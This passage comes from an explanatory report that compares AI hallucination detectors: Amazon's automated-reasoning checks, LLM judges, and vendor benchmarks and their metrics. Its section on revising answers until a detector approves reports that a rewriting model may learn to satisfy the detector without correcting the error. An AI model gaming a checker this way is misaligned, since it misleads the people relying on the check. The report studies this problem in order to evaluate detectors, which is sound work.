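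| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

With credits, the senior can enter and have six cents left. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer when An and colleagues used them as judges. Both assumed, without doing the arithmetic, that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal. The solver found one case in which the senior cannot enter and another in which she can, so it returned "Satisfiable" with both cases.

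The product has seven possible findings, and only "Valid" counts as an approval:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the premises |
| Invalid | The rules and the premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false, depending on facts the answer leaves out |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
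| Translation ambiguous | The models translated the answer in different ways |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the answer |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |

A solver makes essentially no logical mistakes, but it works only on the translation. In the park example, the answer depends on what "final expense" means. The translation applied the tax to the $32.125 that the senior spends. If the phrase meant the $38.125 fee instead, she would need $35.94 and the chatbot would have been right.

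To reduce translation errors, the product gives each translation a confidence score, the share of models whose translations agree with it. By default all the models must agree, and the test used three. Byron Cook, an AWS scientist and one of the paper's authors, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* that if one translation mentions a first-class flight and another a coach flight, the system can ask the customer which they meant. He said the remaining uncertainty about translation is why "we're 99%, not 100%".

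Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translated 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English, and into logic again. When the two logical versions still differed after attempts at repair, a separate classifier measured 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift between the English and the statute as when the logical versions matched. Agreement is good evidence of a faithful translation, but Amrollahi and colleagues warn that two matching versions can both misstate the law.

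*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly et al., 2026), which has several AWS co-authors, examined 950 translations written by language models. In 260 of them, the solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation was not equivalent to the reference version. Using a "less than" sign instead of a "greater than" sign can be enough to cause this. A vote among five translations separated good translations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.863, where 0.5 is guessing, while a model trained for this task reached 0.961. These results come from a benchmark, so they do not give an error rate for Amazon's product, but they show that a vote misses some of these errors.

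The vote also covers only the translation of the answer. To check the translation of the policy, the customer relies mostly on its own staff to read and test the rules. The policy itself may be wrong too. Cook told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that it is "fairly common" for customers to find mistakes in their own rules once a chatbot starts using them. Until they do, the solver will approve answers that repeat the mistake, much as a text-based detector approves a summary that matches an outdated letter.

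A Valid finding also covers only what the variables express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The product might find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The same guide says the product returns findings but never blocks anything. The customer's own software must send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. A firm that ignored the findings would get no protection from the product.

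### The test and its results

The test uses ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents. Many of its answers are correct only under certain conditions, which suits a tool built for rules. An and colleagues took 377 correct answers and added 186 faulty items. They made 172 of these by altering correct answers. They removed a necessary condition from 56, contradicted the policy in 112, and merged incompatible answers in 4. The other 14 were questions that the documents do not answer. Nobody had vetted the rules that the software extracted from the documents.

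Because language models can translate the same text differently each time, An and colleagues ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions. When three translations had to agree, the product approved 169 correct answers and withheld approval from 962. It approved 10 faulty answers and withheld approval from 548. From these counts, they report soundness of 99.4%, precision of 94.4%, recall of 14.9% and accuracy of 42.4%.

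The positive class is correct answers, so the recall figure means the product approved about one correct answer in seven. With hallucinations as the positive class, the same counts give 98.2% recall and an 85.1% false-alarm rate. The product approved very few hallucinations, but nearly two-thirds of the answers it held back were correct.

The soundness figure is also based on only 10 wrong approvals. Because each item ran three times, these could come from as few as four different answers. A few harder items in the test set could have changed the figure noticeably.

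### What soundness rewards

The formula for soundness is

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

A detector could score 100% on this test by approving no answers, because it would make no wrong approvals. The lowest possible score is about 67% (1 − 558/1,689), which a detector would get by approving every answer, including all 558 faulty ones.

As with accuracy, the soundness a firm could report without any detector depends on how often its chatbot makes mistakes. If the chatbot makes one mistake in 200 answers, the firm could switch the detector off and report 99.5% soundness.

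An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness score by abstaining, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. That measure is reasonable for an operator, but a person who has just received an approved answer would care more about precision. On this test, one approval in 18 was wrong.

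In practice, that rate would probably be lower, since a third of the test answers were faulty. If only 2% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and the product's error rates stayed the same, the product would approve about 1,464 correct answers and 4 wrong ones out of 10,000. About one in 400 approved answers would be wrong, compared with one in 50 without a detector. The product would also not approve about 8,300 correct answers.

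Even a small share of wrong approvals adds up at a large company. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) reports an AWS vice-president's example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. He was promoting a newer AWS service that applies automated reasoning to AI agents. At 99.4% soundness, about 590 of every 100,000 decisions would be wrong approvals if a third of the drafts were faulty, as they were in the test.

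The "up to 99%" in AWS's marketing may come from the 99.4%, but this is uncertain because AWS was using the figure in August 2025, three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of the paper. It could come from an earlier test. AWS's launch article, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not name a dataset, and neither does Cook when he repeats the claim in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026). Most readers would take "accuracy in detecting correct responses" to mean either accuracy or the share of correct responses detected, which were 42.4% and 14.9% in the published test. A bank that wants to rely on the 99% should ask AWS what it measured and on which answers.

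### How the judges and classifiers did

An and colleagues ran other detectors on the same items. The last two rows of this table are calculated for comparison.

| Detector | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 50.2% |
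| Three LLM judges, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| LLM judge with a FACTS Grounding prompt | 798 | 85 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 75.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 83.8% |
| MiniCheck | 954 | 195 | 88.5% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | none | 33.0% |

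Amazon's product approved 10 wrong answers, the fewest of the detectors shown and a fifth as many as the judge with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. Amazon's product therefore did best if the only aim is to keep faulty answers from customers. But the judge approved nearly four times as many correct answers, and its approvals were almost as reliable. If Amazon's 179 approvals had been wrong at the judge's rate, they would have included 13 wrong answers instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

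With a single translation, Amazon's product performed about as well as three LLM judges that had to agree. Requiring three matching translations raised soundness to 99.4%, removing 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones. Much of the high soundness therefore comes from withholding approval whenever the translations differ, not from the solver alone.

Another experiment suggests that the extracted rules also make checking stricter, even without a solver. When An and colleagues gave the three LLM judges the rules instead of the policy document, the judges' soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while their recall of correct answers fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

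A judge's strictness also depends on its prompt. With a prompt that An and colleagues wrote around their product's list of findings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 35% of the correct answers and 35 faulty ones. With a prompt from FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark, the same model approved 71% of the correct answers and 85 faulty ones. The table therefore covers only some of the LLM judges a firm could build, and a firm could probably make one stricter or more lenient without changing the model.

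The only other system to exceed 99% soundness was LINC, an academic tool that also translates text into logic. It scored 99.9%, with one wrong approval, but it approved only 75 correct answers and failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. The soundness measure counted those failures in LINC's favour.

### Deferral, vetting and feedback

An and colleagues answer the objection about low recall by arguing that, in a regulated business, a wrong approval such as "you qualify at 0% interest" causes harm at scale, while a withheld approval only defers the answer. The chatbot can use the product's feedback to try again, or the firm can pass the question to a support agent. Low recall therefore means "more deferrals, not more failures", and answers that get a Valid finding need less human review.

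The argument for deferral is strongest where a mistake would do much more harm than a delay. A lender might be willing to send most questions about interest rates to its staff. However, in the test the product withheld approval from 1,510 of 1,689 answers, or 89%. A firm that sent all of those to people would have automated about one answer in nine. An and colleagues also tested vetting and revision, and whether deferral is acceptable depends on how much these can reduce the share of answers withheld.

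Amazon tested the effect of human vetting with two versions of the rules in Ryanair's refund policy. One came straight from the software, and people spent several hours correcting the other. The test had 62 statements and question-answer pairs, some taken from the policy, some written by a language model and some written by three people.

| | Unvetted rules | Vetted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
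| Faulty answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall of correct answers | 25.0% | 45.5% |

Vetting included resolving a conflict between two rules. The airline's policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions in a later section. The software turned both parts into unconditional rules, which conflicted when a test answer granted a refund to a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding. The product returned "Impossible" and identified the two rules, so a person could add the missing exception. The reviewers also found gaps that only the airline could fill, such as whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim.

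Recall rose substantially, but the vetted rules still held back more than half of the correct answers. Soundness reached 100% because wrong approvals fell from two to none. With no errors on 18 faulty answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the vetting, so the reviewers may have fixed some rules in response to items that were later used to calculate the score.

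Vetting also takes more work as documents grow. An and colleagues ran the software on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. They point out that a firm can reuse vetted rules for every later answer, but a bank that often changes its terms would have to repeat some of the vetting.

The feedback test used policies from six businesses, all vetted by people. A language model answered questions about the policies, and whenever the product did not approve an answer, the model used the finding to revise it. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from answers first rated Satisfiable. In the park example, the feedback would show that the outcome depends on credits, and the model could give the customer a better answer by saying so.

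Within five rounds, revision turned 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones into Valid answers, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible ones. An and colleagues found that ambiguous and untranslatable answers usually needed changes to the policy's variables. The 46% is the product's own count of what it approved. It measures how many fewer answers the firm would have to defer, but an independent check would have to establish how many of the new approvals were right.

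### Revising answers until a detector approves

Firms already use detectors this way. AWS's launch article describes a system for electricity companies, built with the consultancy PwC, that rewrites a response when the product finds it Invalid or Satisfiable. A model may learn from the feedback to satisfy the detector without correcting the answer. If the detector cannot recognise an error, a revision containing it will pass and the loop will stop.

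An and colleagues tested this on the altered ConditionalQA answers. Each detector graded an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the answer if the detector did not approve it, and the cycle ran for up to ten rounds. The last column covers the 14 questions that human annotators marked as unanswerable from the document.

| Detector | Approved at the start | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer (of 14) |
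|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three LLM judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One LLM judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding prompt | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 |

The single judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that did the rewriting. It approved nearly every answer after one round, so its approval carried little information. Amazon's product approved far fewer, and the last column is the paper's best evidence for it because people supplied the labels. However, that column covers only 14 questions and counts every approval as an error. The detector would be marked wrong even for approving a good revised answer, such as one admitting that the document didn't address the question.

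An and colleagues also had the strictest detectors grade the final answers of the others. With the three LLM judges as graders, Amazon's product scored 89.9% soundness and the single judge 56.3%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the product had approved only 23.6% of its answers and would have scored 76.4% even if every approval had been wrong. If the usual formula applies, the graders rejected about 43% of the answers approved by Amazon's product and about 44% of those approved by the single judge. These are not error rates, because the graders also reject many correct answers, but they provide no evidence that an approval from Amazon's product was more trustworthy after revision than one from the single judge.

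A firm that uses a revision loop can have a different detector, or a person, check a sample of the answers that passed only after revision. The firm needs to measure the error rate for those answers separately, because the detector's results on first drafts may not apply to them.

### Limits that the authors give

An and colleagues expect the software to perform poorly on policies that contain numerical tables, cross-references or unstated assumptions, unless people vet the rules. All three are common in bank fee schedules and insurance contracts. Ambiguous pronouns and unclear time limits can also cause wrong translations. According to AWS's guide, the product works only in US English and cannot check a response while the chatbot is still writing it.

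Three translations take 5 to 15 seconds on average, compared with a fraction of a second for a small classifier. That may be acceptable for a mortgage enquiry by email but is slow for a live chat, and each round of revision adds another check. An and colleagues expect better language models to improve the translations and lower the cost. Better models would also improve LLM judges, so the comparison could shift in favour of either method.

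The paper also cautions that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the errors chatbots make on their own, and leaves a test on natural errors to future work. AWS has not released the altered answers, so outsiders cannot rerun the test exactly. A customer can run a similar test by having staff label a few hundred of its own chatbot's answers as correct or wrong, then counting how many of each the product approves.

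## Other vendors' accuracy figures and rankings

Amazon's researchers published the counts behind their headline figure, so outsiders can see that the product withheld approval from most correct answers. Other vendors usually publish less. Some report tests on private data, some rank their own products against competitors', and one argues that its system's design prevents hallucinations from reaching users.

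### Abridge's in-house test

Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark, while GPT-4o caught 82%. The benchmark contains over 10,000 realistic clinical encounters. Its claims are realistic lines from clinical notes and versions of those lines that Abridge altered so that the encounter no longer supported them.

Abridge says GPT-4o misses six times as many hallucinations as its own detector does. The published miss rates of 18% and 3% support this, although rounding means the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to about 7. Abridge's *Breakthrough in AI Science* (2025), which announced the results, wrongly restates the claim as "6x more likely to find and fix hallucinations". A detector that finds 97% of errors is about 1.2 times as likely to find a given error as one that finds 82%.

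Abridge also gives no figure for the correction step, in which a second system acts on the detector's flags. If that system wrongly dismissed 5% of the correct flags, nearly 8% of the errors would stay in the draft note instead of 3%.

It also gives no false-alarm rate, so a hospital cannot tell whether Abridge's detector is better than GPT-4o at separating errors from sound claims or just flags more of everything. In Amazon's test, changing the prompt doubled the share of correct answers that one model approved, and a stricter prompt might have raised GPT-4o's 82% too. False alarms can do more damage in a system that edits automatically. If the second system wrongly accepts one, it may delete a symptom that the patient did mention, and the clinician has to notice the omission.

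Abridge grades unsupported claims by severity:

- A *major* claim would most likely harm the patient's care, or has a real chance of causing substantial harm.
- A *moderate* claim could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm.
- A *minimal* claim has little or no effect on care.

Abridge considers subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, among the most serious because they are hard to notice. However, the 97% combines all three grades, so the detector could be safer or more dangerous than the figure suggests, depending on whether the missed 3% were mostly trivial errors or mostly wrong doses. Abridge also does not say whether the 97% counts "questionable inferences" as errors.

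Board-certified physicians spent over a thousand hours on annotation and validation, or about six minutes per encounter if spread evenly over 10,000 encounters. That is not long enough to check a full consultation against its note, so they may have reviewed only a sample. Altered claims don't need a physician to label them, because whoever altered them knows they are wrong. As in Amazon's test, injected errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones the software makes on its own. Abridge trained its detector on more than 50,000 examples. If Abridge altered claims in the same way for training and testing, its detector, unlike GPT-4o, had been trained on the kind of errors in the test.

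The detector compares the note with the transcript, so it cannot catch mistakes in the transcript. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an earlier Abridge white paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, reports that the company's speech recognition missed 3% of medical terms on an internal test, compared with 3.6% for Google's medical model.

The earlier white paper also describes a stronger test. Before Abridge releases a new note-writing system, licensed clinicians compare its notes with the current system's without knowing which system wrote which note. Abridge does not report such a blinded trial for the detector. The company also collects star ratings from clinicians, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for visits in English, but a clinician who overlooked an error could still give five stars.

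The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated. The white paper came out in August 2025, and Abridge now advertises improvements from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A hospital choosing between Abridge's detector and a current general-purpose model would need a new test.

### The Guardrails AI index

Guardrails AI, which sells software that checks what models write, launched a public ranking of more than 20 products in six categories in February 2025 (Guardrails AI, *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index*, 2025). The company's own ProvenanceLLM ranks first on the hallucination page of the *AI Guardrails Index* with 0.766, followed by MiniCheck (0.752), Microsoft (0.648), Vectara (0.632) and Google (0.496). Guardrails AI recommends ProvenanceLLM for "high-stakes applications in finance, legal, and healthcare".

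The leaderboard labels its score column only "Metric". A chart on the index's home page has an axis marked "F1 Score", and the page lists ProvenanceLLM at 0.77, so the scores are probably F1. Guardrails AI does not state there whether hallucinations or sound outputs are the positive class, a choice that can greatly change an F1 score when one class is rare.

The test data include 693 errors of seven types, such as wrong names and pronouns that refer to the wrong person. The breakdown lists no error-free outputs, so readers cannot use it to calculate how common errors are or the false-alarm rate. First-place ProvenanceLLM's lead over second-place MiniCheck is also small, equal to about ten of the 693 items if F1 is treated as a simple percentage.

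The error types match those in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023), a study of mistakes in summaries of conversations. Guardrails AI may have taken its data from that paper, although the matching categories do not prove it. If it did, the index tests detectors on errors made by models from 2023 or earlier, in a task quite unlike answering questions about a loan agreement. A buyer could check this, because Guardrails AI says it has released the dataset and the code.

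The leaderboard lists ProvenanceLLM's response time as 4.3 milliseconds, which is implausibly fast for a check that uses a large language model. The unit is probably seconds. Whichever unit is correct, ProvenanceLLM took about six times as long as second-placed MiniCheck for a nearly identical score, so a firm running a live chatbot might prefer MiniCheck.

The leaderboard also lists no version numbers, which matters for Vectara because outside testers often use HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of its classifier, while Vectara sells a stronger one. On a public set of news summaries, Vectara found that the commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of hallucinations at every source length, while the free version never caught more than 37.7%. A customer could therefore learn little about the paid version from a ranking that tested the free one. However, the paid version's figures come from Vectara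 itself, and its recall on meeting transcripts was only 59% to 73%.

### Whether the order changes with the tester

Other vendors also tend to rank their own products first. Quotient AI, which sells an LLM judge, built a benchmark of 6,500 examples from public datasets. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Quotient's judge came first of seven detectors on this benchmark, with 82.1% accuracy. The products that also appear in the Guardrails AI index ranked by accuracy in the same order as in that index: MiniCheck, Microsoft, Vectara, Google.

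Emery and colleagues publish precision and recall. Quotient's judge, which ranked first, caught 93.2% of the hallucinations, but its precision of 76.4% on a balanced test set implies that it also flagged about 29% of the outputs without hallucinations. If only 2% of a firm's outputs contained a hallucination and these rates held, about 15 of every 16 flags would be false.

Some of that false-alarm rate may come from how Quotient built the test. Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages to each sound example, to imitate a search that returns the wrong documents. They added none to the faulty examples, in case one accidentally supported a faulty answer. Any confusion the irrelevant passages cause therefore lowers a detector's score only on sound examples. Many of the faulty examples were also easy to spot. For summaries, Quotient paired a good summary with an unrelated document, a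 much cruder error than a wrong dose.

The ranking also depends on the type of text. On summaries of government reports, Vectara's free classifier was right 91.5% of the time, Google's detector 88.2%, Quotient's judge 59.7% and MiniCheck 50.9%. Emery and colleagues suggest that detectors which read one sentence at a time flag too much because they can't identify what words such as "it" and "they" refer to. A firm that summarises long reports could therefore pick the wrong product if it relied on the overall ranking.

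Cleanlab's comparison, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025), defines hallucination differently, as any incorrect response, even one that the supplied text supports. By that definition, Cleanlab's trust score was among the top two detectors on all six datasets, ahead of HHEM on each. But HHEM checks only whether the source supports the answer, so the test penalises it for missing errors it was not designed to detect. Cleanlab's score came first outright on questions about COVID-19 research and on questions that required arithmetic. A plain LLM judge shared the lead with it on two financial datasets, so a bank would have gained less from buying the product.

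Sardana and Mueller took some care to be fair. They left out a rival's results on four datasets used in the rival's training, and they published their code. They also dropped several public datasets after finding many wrong labels. That was sensible, but it meant that a vendor chose which datasets to include.

Blue Guardrails, a different company from Guardrails AI, reports the widest gap between its own product and others. Its benchmark uses 69 questions that healthcare professionals sent to drug information centres, together with official European documents about medicines. Seven language models answered each question, and people marked the hallucinations in the 483 answers. The company's *Hallucination Detection Comparison* lists 94.4% accuracy for its own product and between 53.6% and 62.3% for six others, with Amazon's text-based check highest of the six and Vectara's lowest.

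This test is closer to regulated work than the others, because the questions are real and the models made the errors unprompted. The rivals' scores are very low, though. About 45% of the answers contained a hallucination, so a detector that passed every answer would be right about 55% of the time, which is better than Vectara's result. The way Blue Guardrails set the thresholds may be part of the reason. For detectors that return a score, it chose the threshold with the highest F1. With this many hallucinations, a detector can get an F1 of 0.62 by flagging every answer, so that choice could make a weak detector flag too many answers and lower its accuracy. Microsoft's detector could not process the longest sources, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 answers.

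In 2024 Vectara reported that HHEM-2.1 had a higher F1 than judges based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three test sets, though it did not beat RAGAS running on GPT-4. Two of the three sets came from RAGTruth, a public collection of labelled answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by researchers at Vectara and several universities, discloses that Vectara trained the free version of the model partly on RAGTruth's training examples. If the commercial version was trained the same way, it had an advantage over the GPT models on those two sets.

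Tamber and colleagues also report results unflattering to Vectara. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound outputs passed, so guessing would score 50%. On whole summaries, the free version of Vectara's HHEM averaged 65.8% over four datasets, compared with 73.5% for MiniCheck and 77.4% for the best GPT-4o judge.

The same paper introduces a method called FaithJudge, which reached 84.0% on the hardest of the four datasets. FaithJudge uses nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on the errors in each. This works for comparing language models on a fixed set of articles, but a hospital does not have nine annotated summaries of a new clinic note. Even with the annotated summaries, FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 summaries that contained an unwanted hallucination.

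The table compares the products that appear in several of these tests. Each row uses different data, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Measure | Tester's own product | MiniCheck | Microsoft | Vectara | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Probably F1 | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.496 |
| Emery and colleagues, all data | Accuracy | 82.1% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
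| Emery and colleagues, government reports | Accuracy | 59.7% | 50.9% | 50.0% | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| Blue Guardrails | Accuracy | 94.4% | 54–62% | 54–62% | 53.6% | 54–62% |
| Tamber and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 65.8% (Vectara) | 73.5% | Not tested | 65.8% | Not tested |

A vendor's ranking is more credible for other companies' products than for its own. All four testers in the table, even Vectara's own researchers, ranked MiniCheck above Vectara overall. No tester in the table except the seller checked ProvenanceLLM, Quotient's judge or Blue Guardrails' product, so their first-place rankings depend entirely on the seller's choice of data, definition and threshold.

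According to VentureBeat, Vectara says that its corrector, a product that rewrites faulty answers, brings the hallucination rate of small language models below 1%. The corrector acts only when Vectara's detector, HHEM, flags an answer, so any error that HHEM misses stays in the text. If Vectara also used HHEM to measure the final rate, the reported rate would leave out those errors too. A customer could check the figure with one of the other companies' detectors in the testing toolkit that Vectara has released.

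### FlowX's claim of zero hallucination

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the software company FlowX.AI. They accept that language models will always make some unsupported statements, but argue that a well-designed system can stop these from reaching users unnoticed. Its six layers include retrieval from approved documents, checks on each output, and a rule to decline to answer when the evidence is weak. They expect the share of errors that get past all the layers to equal the product of the layers' miss rates. That holds only if the layers' misses are independent, but detectors often miss the same errors.

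One of the checks looks up each extracted value in the source document. In the paper's example, an invoice total scores up to 0.30 for an exact match in the text, 0.40 for appearing next to a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible amount. The correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the total passes only the format and plausibility tests, the score falls to 0.30, and the system sends the document to a person. The method suits forms and invoices better than patient records, where an outdated dose would also produce an exact match.

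Răduță and colleagues say their example of an insurer that cut its hallucination rate from 28% to 8% is hypothetical. To get real results, they wrote a minimal version of the matching check and ran it on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. They did not test FlowX's own product.

The minimal version caught 84.2% of the answers that contained a hallucination, with a precision of 41.5% and an F1 of 0.556. About 35% of the 2,700 answers were faulty, so these figures imply that it missed roughly 150 of 940 faulty answers and wrongly flagged about 1,120 of 1,760 sound ones. Nearly one in five of the answers it passed contained a hallucination. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.52, and a simpler check that accepted only exact matches scored 0.551.

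Răduță and colleagues call the check a strong detector for text written from structured records, where its F1 was 0.776. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 64% of those answers were faulty and that the check flagged around 840 of the 900. Flagging all 900 would have scored about the same, 0.78.

Răduță and colleagues also tried two small commercial language models as judges. The judges scored about 0.85 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, and the matching check scored 0.64. Averaging a judge's score with the check's did slightly worse than using the judge alone. They suggest giving the stronger signal more weight, but they have not yet tested that or the full six-layer system. The title therefore describes a design goal, and the published test gives no error rate for the system a bank or insurer would buy.

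### Private data and what vendors disclose

Vendors have good reasons to keep some test data private. Abridge's test data consist of recorded conversations between patients and clinicians, and a voice or a rare diagnosis can identify a patient even without a name. Law firms must likewise keep client files confidential. Private data can also be a better test, since they resemble the work the product will do and competitors cannot train on them. Public data had already leaked into training in two of the comparisons above.

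But these reasons for withholding the recordings and files don't apply to the counts. Abridge could publish how many correct claims its detector flagged, and at what threshold, without revealing anything about a patient. It could also let an outside group run the test under a confidentiality agreement. Oberst and colleagues say they hope to work toward a common industry framework for comparing products, which would need such figures.

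Companies can repeat each other's tests when the tests use public documents. OpenAI's guide to its hallucination detector describes a test built on 15 public company filings, and Blue Guardrails used public documents about medicines. Such tests don't measure how a detector handles a rambling consultation.

The table lists what each vendor discloses about its own detector. The false-alarm rates for Quotient AI and FlowX are calculated from their published precision, recall and prevalence.

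| Vendor | Test data | Labels | Prevalence | Threshold | Recall | False alarms | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abridge | Private, over 10,000 encounters | Physicians; some errors injected | Not given | Not given | 97% | Not given | None cited; data private |
| Guardrails AI | 693 errors, plus any sound outputs | Seven error types; labellers not named | Not given | Not given | Not on leaderboard | Not on leaderboard | None cited; data and code released |
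| Quotient AI (Emery and colleagues) | 6,500 examples from public sets | Mostly human; many errors constructed | About 50% | Yes-or-no verdict | 93% | About 29% | None cited |
| Vectara, HHEM-2.3 | Public sets | From the public sets | Not given | 0.5 | At least 76% on news, 59–73% on meetings | Precision only | None cited |
| Cleanlab (Sardana and Mueller) | Six public sets | From the public sets; some sets dropped | Not given | Curves cover every threshold | Curves only | Curves only | None cited; code released |
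| Blue Guardrails | 483 answers about medicines | Human | About 45% | Not in headline results | Headline gives accuracy only | Headline gives accuracy only | None cited |
| FlowX, minimal version (Răduță and colleagues) | 2,700 public answers | Human | 35% | Set on separate training data | 84% | About 64% | None cited; code released |

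## Public benchmarks and the quality of their labels

A public benchmark is a fixed set of AI outputs, each labeled as hallucinated or sound. Anyone can run a detector on the set and compare its results with the labels. Vendors train and test their products on the same few benchmarks. Outside researchers can also check the labels themselves. In one of the most widely used benchmarks, they found many hallucinations that the original annotators had missed.

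### How a benchmark is built

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) gives an example from its benchmark, TRIVIA+. The source is a passage about the Battle of Gettysburg. A language model gives a three-sentence answer to a question about the date, and annotators compare each sentence with the passage. They mark two sentences as supported and the other as "not mentioned", because its figure of "over 50,000 casualties" is not in the passage. The whole answer counts as a hallucination if any sentence is unsupported. A detector then classifies the answer, and its score depends on how often its verdicts match the labels.

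TRIVIA+ counts the casualty figure as a hallucination even though historians accept it, so the benchmark measures groundedness and not factual accuracy. Its instructions also require annotators to accept a clearly wrong sentence if the source supports it. An older benchmark, RAGTruth (2024), also counts true but unsupported additions as hallucinations, but it tags them separately so that users who care only about false statements can leave them out.

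The rule for turning word-level labels into one label per answer can change the measured hallucination rate several times over. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examines 1,959 RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. If one marked phrase is enough to count an answer as hallucinated, the rate is 62%. It falls to 26% if at least 10% of the answer's text must be marked, and to 7% if the threshold is 25% of the text. A hospital would want to count every answer with a marked phrase, because a wrong dose takes up very little of a clinical note.

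For detectors that point to the exact words at fault, the score also depends on the unit in which the benchmark marks errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give an example in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether that unit is the character, word, name or sentence. A buyer therefore cannot compare two detectors by their scores on different benchmarks.

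Later tests draw heavily on three older sets:

- **HaluEval** has 20,000 question-answering examples, half of them wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the wrong answers on request, so the errors are injected. The sources are only a few sentences long.
- **RAGTruth** has nearly 18,000 answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied text or data. The errors are natural, and people marked the words at fault. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels detailed enough to test detectors word by word.
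- **FaithBench** has summaries from ten models, also with natural errors and human labels. Its creators concentrated on difficult cases, so a detector will probably do better on ordinary summaries than its FaithBench score suggests.

### Injected and natural errors

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, built TRIVIA+ because few benchmarks combined natural errors, human labels and long sources. They took questions and source texts from five public datasets, which include Wikipedia articles, web pages and COVID-19 research. They asked an unnamed commercial model the questions and kept those where its answer shared few words with the reference answer, since such answers are more likely to be wrong. They then asked two open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, these questions. The result was 3,224 answers, 35% of which contained a hallucination, probably a higher rate than a random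 sample of questions would give.

They then tested several detectors on TRIVIA+ and the older sets. These included Mistral 7B, a small language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on examples from each benchmark in turn, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge with no special training. The false-alarm rates in this table are approximations derived from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

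| | HaluEval (injected) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector: F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Recall | 99.3% | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 9% | 30% |
| LLM judge: F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Recall | 87.2% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 24% | 20% | 29% |

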